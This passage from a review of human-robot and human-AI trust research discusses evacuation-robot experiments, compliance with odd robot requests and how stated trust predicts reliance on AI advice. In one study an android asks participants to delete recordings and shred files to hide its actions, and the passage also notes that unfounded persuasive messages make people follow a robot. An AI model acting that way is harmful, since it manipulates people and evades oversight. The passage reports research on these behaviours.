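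Few people showed the opposite mismatch, reporting trust but going without the robot. Four of the 90 people in the bonus version and one person in the emergency version did this. Of the four, three had no complaint about the robot and just wanted to try the maze themselves, and the other gave an unclear answer. None of the four seems to have reported trust out of politeness. The survey counted the person in the emergency version as trusting the robot because they agreed that trust had played a part in their decision, but they explained that they had trusted the robot *not* to find the exit.

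In the bonus version, 22 people used a bad robot again and said they trusted it. Six of them had not realised that it had performed poorly, so their trust does not show that they forgave its failure.

### Apologies and promises in a virtual office

Another online experiment used a procedure closer to that of the smoke study. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had a simulated robot guide people to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or with a detour through another room. A message then announced a fire alarm and warned participants that they would die if they did not get out quickly. They had 30 seconds to leave. The robot pointed to an exit without a sign, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Participants could also go back to the main entrance.

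The analysis covers 319 people in eight groups. In the two groups whose robot gave no message, 71% followed a robot that had guided them directly and 24% followed one that had taken a detour. Similar shares, 66% and 21% respectively, said that they had trusted the robot in the emergency. Of everyone who did not follow the robot, 85% took the nearby marked exit. When people could see a good alternative and had a reason to doubt the robot, most used the alternative.

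In the other groups, the robot took the detour, and the researchers tested whether a message would make people more likely to follow it in the emergency. Some groups saw a speech bubble above the robot as soon as it reached the meeting room, with either an apology for taking so long or the words "I promise to be a better guide next time." Others saw the same apology, or a promise to do better "this time", during the emergency. Neither early message significantly increased the share of people who followed the robot, which was 24% in the group without a message. Both late messages did, raising it to about the level for the robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the late messages did more than draw attention to the robot.

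Robinette, Howard and Wagner suggest that a promise about "next time" is weak because there may never be a next time, whereas a promise about "this time" concerns a choice the person already faces. The evidence for this conjecture is better for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the two apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.09). In his slides, Wagner reports a follow-up in which trust was 23% with the earliest message, 33% and 58% with two intermediate versions, and 70% with the latest. The effect of timing may therefore be gradual, and it may depend partly on memory of the message or of the mistake.

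The researchers also excluded the 29% of participants who could not correctly recall the robot's message. People who remembered the message may have been watching the robot, and so been more likely to follow it. The exclusion could therefore exaggerate the effect of any message compared with none. It is less of a problem for comparing early and late messages, since the same rule applied to both.

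A third late message, "This exit is closer," also restored following, although the exit was no closer than the marked one and participants did not try to check. None of these messages made the robot more reliable. Designers could use them to get people to follow a robot, but they would work equally well for a robot that was about to lead people somewhere dangerous.

### Crowds running the other way

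In a real evacuation there are usually other people to follow, and Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, note that an evacuee may prefer following them to following a robot. They tested this in a simulation in which the robot led to the right while, for some participants, a crowd ran to the left. They also compared *shepherding*, in which one robot accompanies the person to the exit, with *handoff*, in which robots standing at junctions each point the way to the next. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, gives the share of participants who followed.

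| | Shepherding robot | Handoff robots |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by a shepherding robot reduced following by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd and by more than 33 when there was one. Perhaps people who doubt a robot still follow it unless they have somewhere else to go, such as where a crowd is running. Handoff robots persuaded so few people that a mistake could hardly lower the number further.

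Wagner cites a similarly low figure from a 2015 experiment by Boukas and colleagues, in which a physical robot guided people during a simulated evacuation and influenced only about 12% of them to follow it. People therefore do not always follow a robot that is physically present. Wagner knew of no other test of a physical evacuation robot with human participants outside his own research.

Wagner adds that people's recorded movements through the simulation often conflict with what they say they did. Some follow the robot at first and then change their minds. A yes-or-no record of whether someone followed doesn't show this, and a survey answer given afterwards may not either.

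In another simulation, which the laboratory ran to study robots that explain themselves, the robot led people in a figure of eight around office cubicles before the emergency. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, cite this simulation and the smoke study as evidence that people tend to follow a robot in an emergency whatever mistakes it has made. That claim is too strong as a summary of the laboratory's work, because 24% of people followed the robot in the virtual office and half refused a bad robot in the maze.

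### A second test in a real building

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports new experiments that the laboratory, by then at Pennsylvania State University, ran in a physical building. The 112 participants took part alone or in groups, under a range of conditions. A smoke alarm went off unexpectedly, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit.

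In one condition described in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 14 people aged 20 to 65 each received $50 to read a paper and answer questions about it. A remotely controlled robot with two arms led each participant to a cubicle. Four minutes after the participant sat down, the researchers set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned to the door and gestured towards it. Participants could leave by the door they had entered or follow the robot to an exit farther away. Both had exit signs, and nobody gave participants a reason to prefer one. Twelve of the 14 followed the robot.

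This answers part of the objection to the 2016 study. The description includes alarms but no smoke, so people were probably not just avoiding a smoky hallway when they did not take the way they knew. The result supports the finding that people follow an unfamiliar robot during an alarm. But the robot in this condition had guided them correctly to the cubicle, so the result does not show whether people would follow a robot after watching it fail.

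In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) planned further variations in which the robot changes direction halfway, has to guide people through a closed door, or meets actors who ignore it. They wanted the physical experiments partly to improve their simulations, in which the crowd ran at a fixed speed towards an exit out of sight. Real evacuees tend to be confused at first and look around for information, so the simulated crowd may have been more persuasive than a real one.

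### Why the building and the screen may disagree

Experiments in virtual and real buildings give fairly similar results when the robot has made no mistake, but they disagree about people who have seen it fail. Without a mistake, 71% and 75% of people in the two virtual offices followed a robot that stayed with them, compared with 12 of 14 and 13 of 13 in real buildings.

| Setting | People who had seen poor guidance | Urgency | Stakes | Main alternative | Followed | Reported trust |
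|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze on a screen, bonus | 60 | Shrinking bonus | Up to $1 | Searching alone | 70% | 40% |
| Maze on a screen, emergency | 60 | 60-second countdown | Imagined survival | Searching alone | 50% | About 36% |
| Office on a screen | 58 | 30-second countdown | Imagined survival | Marked exit in view | 24% | 21% |
| Real building, 2016 | 13 | Smoke and alarm | Apparent fire | Marked exit they had entered by | 100% | Stated trust, no percentage given |

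The small sample in the real building makes that result imprecise but cannot explain the contrast with the virtual office. Thirteen out of 13 is compatible with a long-run rate of 75% or more, and the 24% in the virtual office with a rate between about 15% and 37%. The participants also differed, since the 2016 study used mostly students and the online studies used a broader group with an average age of about 32. Nobody has run the same procedure on both groups to see whether this difference matters.

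Robinette suspected that people under time pressure treat the robot as an authority. Urgency alone doesn't explain this well, because the virtual emergencies were also urgent, and those were the ones with a countdown. In the maze, introducing an emergency even made people less likely to stay with a bad robot. If urgency increases obedience, it must do so through the bodily alarm of a real emergency, which a timer on a screen at home may not produce. Robinette and colleagues make the same point about adrenaline, and say they cannot tell whether the staged or the virtual emergencies are closer to a real fire.

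Physical presence is another possible explanation. Wagner's group has compared virtual, filmed and physical robots, but only on how well people understood their directions, and the results were similar. *Virtual reality check* compared a service robot in the real world, in virtual reality and on a screen. It found no evidence that the setting changed how much trust people reported or how far they kept from the robot. Neither comparison involved danger, and keeping one's distance from a service robot is very different from following it out of a burning building. Wagner reports "mixed results" from his laboratory's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments.

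The alternatives to following the robot could explain much of the difference between the simulations and the building. In the virtual office, a sign pointed to another exit, and most people who left the robot went there. In the smoke study, few people noticed the sign, and the way back led into the smoky hallway. Maze players also decided on a screen, before setting off, whether they wanted a guide, whereas in the building the robot was already waiting outside the door, so participants had to turn away from it to refuse. Researchers have varied the alternatives within simulations, as with the running crowd, but have not matched them between a simulation and a building.

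Just before the alarm in the virtual office, the researchers asked each participant whether the robot had done a good job of guiding them. Only 36% of those who had taken the detour said yes. Having just written down that the robot was a bad guide may also have made people more critical of it and less inclined to follow it. In the smoke study, participants read a magazine article between the poor guidance and the alarm, which gave them time to think about something else. An experimenter could test whether the question had this effect by leaving it out.

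Virtual reality allows researchers to control more of these differences at once. In a test designed by Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, participants first meet a physical robot in the laboratory, then put on a headset and see the same robot in a virtual copy of the room. They slide their feet to walk through virtual university buildings. The robot tells them that they may leave by any exit and has them choose one themselves, so that they can't later assume the experiment required them to follow it. In the next building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a fire breaks out or a gunman attacks, and the robot tries to lead them away from clearly marked exits.

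*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) adds the comparison that the smoke study lacked. In one version of the gunman scenario, the robot announces an emergency and switches itself off, which shows what people do without its guidance. In the other versions, a more or a less humanlike robot gives bad advice and finally tries to lead the participant past nearby exits to a distant one close to the gunman. Participants rate how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seems before and after the attack, but rate their willingness to trust it in future only at the end. Holbrook and colleagues report that people took the scenario seriously and behaved much as in earlier physical experiments, but they give no following rates. They define overtrust by how far people follow the robot, so a trust rating taken after the navigation errors and before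 the first shot would help to identify people who follow it without trusting it.

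## Obeying odd or risky requests from robots

Researchers have tested odd requests, such as asking someone to pour orange juice into a friend's plant, with robots that worked well and with robots that had just made mistakes. It is harder to think of a good reason to obey such a request than to follow a robot out of a smoky building, where a person may reasonably suppose that the robot knows the way.

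### Letters, orange juice and a laptop

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015), in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, invited 40 people, one at a time, to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. Each participant played a guest who had come to have lunch with a friend, but the friend was out and a robot assistant received them. The robot worked correctly for some guests, while for others it carried out their choices wrongly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then made the same four requests to everyone.

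| Request | Complied | Can the guest undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Throw away a pile of unopened letters | 90% | Yes, by taking them out of the bin |
| Pour orange juice into a plant | 68% (27 of 40) | No |
| Pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe | 100% | Yes, by putting it back |
| Log in to the friend's account with a password from the robot | 100% | Only partly, since the guest now knows the password |

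The figure for the juice comes from *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot*, by Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, and the other three come from Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*. The four rates average 89.4%, which is also the overall figure in a University of Hertfordshire press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*.

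Guests who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the other guests. The maze experiment with a cash bonus had a similar result.

This result is uncertain because the juice is the only request that many people refused, and 40 people are too few to detect a moderate difference between the two groups. If the groups were equal in size, the difference would not be statistically significant even if 16 of 20 people obeyed the correct robot and 11 of 20 obeyed the faulty one. The robot's mistakes also had little to do with its requests. A robot that takes a wrong turn in the living room may still be right about which letters its owner wants to throw away.

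Salem and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to do things they could not undo. The low rate of compliance with the juice request fits this finding, but the login fits less well, because a guest cannot unsee private files. The login had a harmless purpose, and the robot's knowledge of the password may have looked like the owner's permission. Pouring juice on a plant has no obvious purpose, so some of the 13 people who refused may have been put off by the pointlessness of the request rather than by the lasting damage.

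Mistakes do not always lower people's ratings of a robot. *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (Sarkar, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) adapted the Hertfordshire design to factory work. Participants built a toy racing car with a robot that, in some conditions, failed to pick up a part or gave wrong instructions. Their ratings of its trustworthiness, and even of its competence, did not differ significantly between the faulty robot and the one that made no mistakes.

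### A robot in the room

Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *The benefits of interactions with physically present robots over video-displayed agents*, compared how people responded to a robot in the same room and to one on video. According to Aroyo, people obeyed the physical robot more, even when it asked them to throw books in the trash. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017), in *Piggybacking Robots*, cite the same experiment as evidence that people consider a robot more trustworthy when it is present. People's actions and opinions therefore both favoured the physical robot.

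Presence could raise compliance without increasing trust, though, because it is more awkward to refuse someone who is standing there. Touch seems to add to the pressure. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, people showed more interest in a course if the robot touched their hand while asking about it, even though the touch gave them no information about the course's quality.

### A robot at the dormitory door

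Booth and colleagues tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. In March 2016 they put a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where signs discouraged residents from letting strangers in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents. A hidden operator drove the robot, which asked people to let it in or out. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub.

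| | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Most people who were alone turned the plain robot away, and many of those who met it said they couldn't tell what it was for. When it carried cookies, almost everyone thought it was making a delivery. Carrying a box gave the robot an obvious reason to be there but didn't make it any safer. Groups let it in with or without cookies, often laughing about how strange or cool it was.

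In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. People helped it in 13 of those 15, compared with 51% of the trials in which nobody mentioned a bomb. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but fear of a bomb evidently did not stop most people from helping. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed someone else, such as the security guard, would deal with the danger.

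Some of these people may not have thought of a bomb until after they had opened the door, because the count includes fears that came up in the interview afterwards. The interview may also have drawn out more fears from those who helped than from those who refused, because Booth and colleagues report asking helpers what "concerns or hesitations" they had had, but asking the others only why they had refused.

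The interviewers also asked people to rate their trust in autonomous systems from 1 to 5. Those who gave higher ratings were more likely to have helped the robot (r = 0.38), so stated trust matched behaviour to some extent. But the ratings could not explain the effect of the cookies. People who met the plain robot alone at the entrance gave an average rating of 3.10. Those who met the delivery robot alone gave an average of 3.06, although they were four times as likely to let the robot in. A question about autonomous systems in general may be too broad to predict how someone will respond to a particular robot.

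Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which is a strict standard because people also hold doors open for other people. They cite a US government report in which undercover agents tried to enter restricted areas of airports by following employees and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. The study did not test a human stranger at the same dormitory door, so it is hard to say how much of the robot's success came from trust in robots.

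### Secrets, hints and a bet

Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018), in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, programmed a robot to collect personal information, win people's confidence and then try to persuade them to take a risk, as a con artist would. The 61 participants met the robot, a childlike humanoid called iCub, in a room furnished as a playroom. Aroyo's thesis reports the full results.

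iCub began with small talk. It asked for people's date of birth, their Facebook username and the names of their boss, siblings and pets, which are the sort of details that websites use to check someone's identity before resetting a password. Of the participants, 92% answered every question. But they rated the questions as unintrusive, at 2.4 out of 7, and said that they would have told a person much the same. They had also signed a form that promised confidentiality. Their openness was real, but there is little sign that it depended on the listener being a robot, except for five people who said they felt freer with a machine because it had no hidden motives.

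Participants then went on a treasure hunt, with €7.50 for anyone who found five hidden eggs within 20 minutes. iCub pointed to each hiding place when asked, and between 93% and 100% of people searched where it pointed, depending on the egg. Early in the game, many of those who failed to find the egg there looked elsewhere. By the fifth egg, everyone who failed to find it went back to iCub for another hint. The hints were always correct, so people were relying on a good adviser and had no chance to over-rely on it.

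The 37 people who found all five eggs then received an offer. If they found a sixth egg, iCub told them, they would double their money, and if they failed they would lose it all. It added that it thought they should try. All 37 accepted, including 16 who had scored above 90% on a test of risk aversion. Only 16 of the 37 found the egg, so the average payout under the rules would have been about €6.50, a euro less than they already had. (The researchers in fact paid everyone €15.)

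When asked later, 62% of the gamblers said iCub had influenced their decision. It is unknown how many would have gambled without its encouragement, because no group received the offer in another way. They may also have gambled because the stake was small or because they had just found all five eggs, and some said they were excited to go on playing. On average, they touched iCub's chest to accept about a second before it finished speaking, though they could also read its words on a screen.

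Stated trust rose alongside this compliance. After the game, people rated iCub as more benevolent than before, and those who had gambled and lost also rated it as more capable. Although they lost the bet, iCub had never given them a false hint.

### An android with a professor's face

In another experiment in Aroyo's thesis, people obeyed a robot while losing some of their faith in it. The robot was an android copy of the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The 16 participants in the analysis believed they were there to judge how well it taught school lessons. Between lessons, it made requests unrelated to teaching, several of which broke rules the experimenter had just given them. It asked for a selfie in a room where signs forbade photographs. Later it asked them to go behind a forbidden curtain, delete recordings from a computer and shred files marked confidential, so that the experimenter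 would not find out what it had done.

If a participant hesitated, the android repeated the request up to twice. Aroyo gave a full point for obeying at once, less for obeying after a repetition and nothing for refusing. Participants scored 90% on requests the group considered socially appropriate and 75% on those it considered inappropriate. As at Hertfordshire, they were less willing to do things that could not be undone, here deleting data and shredding paper.

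Participants' ratings of the android's integrity fell from 27.3 points before the session to 22.7 after it, which is reasonable given that their android teacher had asked for help with a cover-up. Ratings of its ability and benevolence stayed about the same. Trust ratings before the session did not predict who would obey, but participants who obeyed more reported higher overall trust afterwards (p = 0.04). Perhaps they wanted to think well of an android they had gone along with. Or the later ratings may just have been better informed, since participants had seen the android only on video when they gave the first ones. The pattern may also be due to chance, because the study had 16 participants and tested many correlations.

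### People who say no to robots

High rates of compliance with a robot are easier to interpret when a human makes the same request for comparison, but neither the Hertfordshire nor the Harvard experiment included a human. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* reports two experiments that did, in which a coach urged people to continue practising a task after they had said they wanted to stop. A human coach got more compliance than any of the robots, although most people obeyed the robots too. Military cadets were no more obedient to a robot than civilians were.

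Outside the laboratory, people can be much less respectful of robots. During the field study *Too good to be true* (2024), 21 people stole cookies from a small humanoid robot and nine touched it uninvited, most of them pressing its power button repeatedly. The robot told them not to touch it or not to take cookies without permission. Two people walked away, but most of the others were amused and touched it more, until the experimenters stepped in. Nobody treated the human in the same role this way. The study's main finding was that people turned down free gifts from the robot because they suspected bad intentions, which is also evidence against a general habit of trust.

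Washburn and colleagues had students follow a delivery robot around a university library in Nevada and drop off packages. When the robot stopped outside a common room that might have been private, nine of the eleven people who were alone with an unlabelled package left it on the floor outside. Of the seven people who were alone with a labelled package, five went in. All seven groups went in, with or without a label, similar to the groups at Harvard.

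The robot later stopped in front of an emergency exit, and nobody opened the door for it. Washburn and colleagues take this as evidence that people did not overtrust the robot. But the robot only beeped and waited, and participants said they were unsure what it wanted, so their inaction does not show that they refused a request. When the robot bumped against the door, all three people who saw this thought it had broken down. The researchers conclude that a sufficiently visible fault can deter people, but three people are too few to show this reliably.

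### Mistakes that matter to the person

*A matter of consequences* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of robot errors whose consequences varied in severity. In one, 154 people worked through an interactive storyboard about a virtual robot, so they were responding to an imagined situation. In the other, six people met a physical robot repeatedly over three weeks while the researchers tracked their trust in it. Errors reduced trust more when they had severe consequences and when they came early.

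The finding about severity may help explain why other researchers have seen robot errors have so little effect on trust. Rossi and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Aroyo's group in which the robot iCub had mechanical faults but recovered by itself, and people's trust in it did not fall. But most of the evidence on severity comes from a storyboard, and people who imagine a dangerous mistake may react differently from people who have just experienced one.

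In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024), robots made mistakes while washing and feeding people. One robot wiped shaving cream off a participant's shin, as a carer might wash a patient in bed. Another brought a spoonful of food to the participant's mouth. Each task had nine rounds. The first three went well, and three of the other six contained planned errors. The washing robot might press down on the leg until the experimenters stopped it, and the feeding robot might fling food at the participant.

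Ten younger adults, with a median age of 26, tried both robots. Their trust in the washing robot fell after the first errors and then recovered, although the errors continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed low. Nine residents of a home for older people, with a median age of 83, tried only the feeding robot. Their trust did not change significantly, but nine people are too few to rule out a real drop. Wald and colleagues had expected errors to affect older people more. In interviews, the older participants tended to judge the robot by things other than its errors, such as its cost or whether such machines were ethical. None of them had worked with robots before, whereas half of the younger group had, so experience may matter more than age here.

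All of these results are ratings. The participants could not control the robots, and nobody recorded whether they would have refused another spoonful. The study therefore shows that errors during physical care can lower stated trust, at least among younger adults, but it does not show that people would stop using the robot.

### Doing what a robot asks without trusting it

Salem and colleagues later examined their participants' written explanations in *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015). Of the 40 people, 26 (65%) described following instructions without question, as if on autopilot. Eight (20%) mentioned that they were in an experiment or said they would not normally behave like this, and six (15%) expressed regret. The researchers did not ask directly whether the experiment had influenced people, so the true number may be higher. Some admitted they would have done anything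 the robot asked because the experience was so new, and some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher.

A few explanations do sound like trust. One participant wrote, "I would expect of a robot to always give me the right answer." This person also trusted that somebody had programmed the robot properly. Some of iCub's players similarly reasoned that an ethical programmer must have made it. Such trust in a robot's makers would tell us little about how the same people would treat a robot of unknown origin. At Harvard, 13 of 16 students refused the plain robot, which suggests that many would be more careful.

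People can also comply out of curiosity. One Harvard student let the delivery robot in only to share a video of it. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, all but three participants agreed to hit a robot when asked to. Their reasons included obedience to authority, curiosity about how a supposedly shatterproof robot would break, and the belief that hitting it was necessary for the experiment. Their compliance would be hard to describe as trust in the robot they were hitting, but their reasons closely resemble those that people gave at Hertfordshire for obeying one.

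Politeness is the hardest motive to remove, because refusing any request can feel rude. The Harvard experiment took place outside the laboratory, but closing a door on someone was still awkward. *A Matter of Height* (2025) separates a robot's request from the experimenter's in a different way. After participants finish a computer task, the researchers tell them the experiment is over. While they wait for their credits, a robot brings them a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire, and the researchers count how many questions they agree to answer. Participants don't have to help to finish the experiment, and helping takes time. But the questionnaire is tedious rather than dangerous, so a person can be generous to the robot without trusting it with anything.

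## How far stated trust predicts the use of AI advice

Politeness should matter less when people read an AI's advice on a screen than when a robot asks them for a favour, because nobody is there to offend. Even so, their opinion of the adviser can be a poor guide to how they use the advice. Musso and Kappes (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, found that people tended to prefer human advisers, but AI and human advice influenced their decisions about equally.

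### Human and AI advisers in an investment game

Musso and Kappes ran two studies at City St George's, University of London, with 138 and 578 participants. Participants rated their preference for an AI or human adviser on a scale from 0 (strong preference for AI) to 100 (strong preference for a human). They also played an investment game for money, with 32 rounds in the first study and 26 in the second. In each round they chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and made a final choice.

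The average preference in the first study was 56.78, slightly favouring human advice over AI advice. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so people typically moved a little less than halfway towards the advice. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human, and the second study replicated these results.

Participants who would rather have had a human adviser could only choose between the AI's advice and their own first guess. They may have followed the AI because its advice looked better than the guess. The woman in the maze made a similar choice when she took a guide she distrusted over no guide.

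The game is a weak test of how strong distrust affects behaviour, because an average of 57 is a mild preference. Musso and Kappes report that people with a strong preference did make more use of advice from the source they preferred. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their use of it better than their preference did. This fits Lee and See's sequence, in which intentions come between attitudes and behaviour.

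The university's later work included three experiments with more than 1,250 participants. According to a November 2026 summary by the news agency pressetext, it found that an aversion to AI does not reduce AI's influence on people's decisions. The first two studies support a narrower claim, that a mild preference for humans makes little difference to that influence.

Musso and Kappes present their result as good news because AI could improve the decisions even of people who dislike it. But if the advice had been bad, the same 0.43 would have been a concern, because AI could have made those people's decisions worse.

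### Imagined advice and paid advice

When researchers ask people to imagine receiving advice, people usually respond less favourably to advice from AI. The University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 people in the United States imagined getting stock market advice. They were generally less likely to say they would follow it if they knew AI had helped produce it.

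Merkle (2025), in *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, ran three experiments with 1,176 participants and money at stake. Participants who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT followed them more often, and were more satisfied with them, than those who received recommendations from a financial professional. But when people could choose their adviser, a majority picked the professional.

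Merkle's explanation is that people are unsure what AI can do until they see an actual recommendation. The people in the Auckland study judged an adviser in the abstract, which may be why they were more sceptical, although the two studies also differed in their participants and tasks. If Merkle is right, a low opinion of AI mostly affects whether people consult it, and once they see the advice, they judge the advice itself.

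However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* reports a meta-analysis showing that people strongly prefer human advice when they have to decide whether to follow it, but rate AI advice as equally valid when they are only bystanders. So the preference for human advice is more than talk, since it holds when people have a decision to make.

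### Moral advice that people said had not influenced them

Krügel and colleagues studied a different kind of self-report in 2023, in an early experiment with ChatGPT. They gave people a dilemma about whether to sacrifice one life to save five, along with an argument ChatGPT had written for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT's advice on such questions was inconsistent, but each participant saw only one side. People's judgements shifted towards the argument they had read, and most denied that it had influenced them.

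Participants who denied that ChatGPT had influenced them did not necessarily distrust it. They could have thought well of it and still believed that they had made up their own minds. They could not check this, because they could not know what they would have answered without the advice. The researchers could detect the influence only by comparing groups, so they could not tell which of the people who denied it were wrong.

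People also report disliking moral advice from machines. Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, describes research in which people favoured human moral advisers even when the AI gave identical advice. Dislike of the AI's advice and its influence were studied in separate experiments, so we can't tell whether the people who disliked the advice were also swayed by it. However, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people accepted an AI's advice despite having reservations about the system.

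### More trust in the AI, but the same donations

Stated trust can also be high without any visible effect on behaviour. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some did so with another participant, and some decided alone. The analysis covers 572 people, including those who acted as advisers.

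People who had chatted with ChatGPT rated their adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than people who had chatted with a human rated theirs. That is a large difference for an experiment of this kind, but donations hardly differed between the two groups.

| | ChatGPT | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Advisers who affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
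| Advisers who suggested an amount | 64% | 33% | – |
| Average amount suggested | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

ChatGPT usually endorsed what the person already wanted to do, so following its advice would not usually have changed their decision. When advisers suggested a sum, ChatGPT and the humans suggested almost the same one. Two people could therefore trust their advisers to very different degrees, follow them equally faithfully and donate the same amount, so similar donations do not show that people ignored an adviser they trusted.

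Maier and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, outside any conversation, how it would divide the money. It gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. If it had argued for that in the chats, the experiment would have been a better test of whether trust leads to influence.

People who received advice from ChatGPT gave £4.60 less on average than those who decided alone. The data are compatible with a difference of anywhere from about £10 less to £1 more, so they don't establish that the two groups gave the same amount.

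### A correlation with the wrong sign

The experiments so far mostly compare group averages. To find out whether people who trust an AI more also follow it more, researchers need to measure both in each person. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people who checked facts with the help of a language model.

Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. The model labelled each claim true or false and gave a confidence level. Two groups also saw written explanations, a different kind for each group, and a third group saw none. Everyone could open two documents that the model had used as evidence. They then chose whether to use the model's prediction or do more research. The model was wrong about half of the claims, and participants used 73% of its correct predictions and 36% of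 its incorrect ones.

At the end, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the system. Those who reported more trust had used its predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.425. But Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations between trust and use within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Taken at face value, these mean that within each group, people who trusted the AI more followed it less.

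A correlation can change sign when a researcher pools several groups, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. For example, if one group trusted and followed the AI far more than another, the pooled data could show a positive correlation even if the correlation within each group was negative. But these groups used very similar shares of the predictions (52%, 58% and 54%), and their trust did not differ significantly.

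Pooling cannot be the explanation, given the published figures. A pooled correlation is the sum of a part due to differences between the groups and a part due to differences within them. Group membership accounts for only about 1.75% of the variation in how often people used the predictions, so the between-group part cannot exceed the square root of 0.0175, or about 0.13, however much the groups differed in trust. If the correlation were negative within every group, the pooled correlation would be below 0.13. It is reported as 0.425, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong or describe something else.

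The three negative correlations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35) probably belong to a different comparison. Warren and colleagues also found that people who trusted the AI less were more likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence. That correlation was −0.29, which is exactly the average of the three. Misplaced figures would explain the contradiction, though only the raw data could settle it, and the positive correlation is more credible. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* repeats the same figures without resolving the contradiction, and renames the questionnaire measure from "trust" to "subjective reliance", which makes it sound like a measure of behaviour rather than attitude.

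The link between distrust and evidence fits how people used the system. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Checking was easy because the two documents were a click away on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Distrust may change people's decisions less when they have to leave the page and search to check a claim.

### What a correlation means for one decision

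The correlation in the fact-checking study may be higher than usual. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence (reliance) on it. They describe the average correlation across people as "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

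A correlation is easier to picture as a number of people. If trust and reliance both followed a bell curve and were unrelated, 50 out of 100 people with above-average trust would also rely on the system more than average.

| Correlation | Variation in reliance that trust accounts for | People out of 100 with above-average trust who also rely more than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 56 |
| 0.425 | 18% | 64 |
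| 0.7 | 49% | 75 |

With a correlation of the size Warren and colleagues found, about a third of the more trusting people would rely on the AI less than average. A single decision is even harder to predict, because the correlation is based on how often each person used the AI over eight claims, and chance affects one decision more than a total of eight.

Their figures imply that people used about 0.9 more of the eight predictions for each extra point on the five-point trust scale. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust would use about 63% of the predictions, and someone one standard deviation below would use about 47%. An employer who knew only an employee's trust rating could therefore guess whether the employee would use a given prediction little better than by chance. Whether the AI was right made a much bigger difference. People used 73% of its correct predictions and 36%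 of its wrong ones, presumably because they could read the evidence.

Trust ratings match behaviour more closely when people are asked about a choice they have just made, as in the emergency maze, where the correlation was 0.75. But these ratings can't be used to predict the choice, because they are collected after it. Warren and colleagues also asked about trust afterwards, so some of their participants may have come to trust the AI because its verdicts had matched the evidence.

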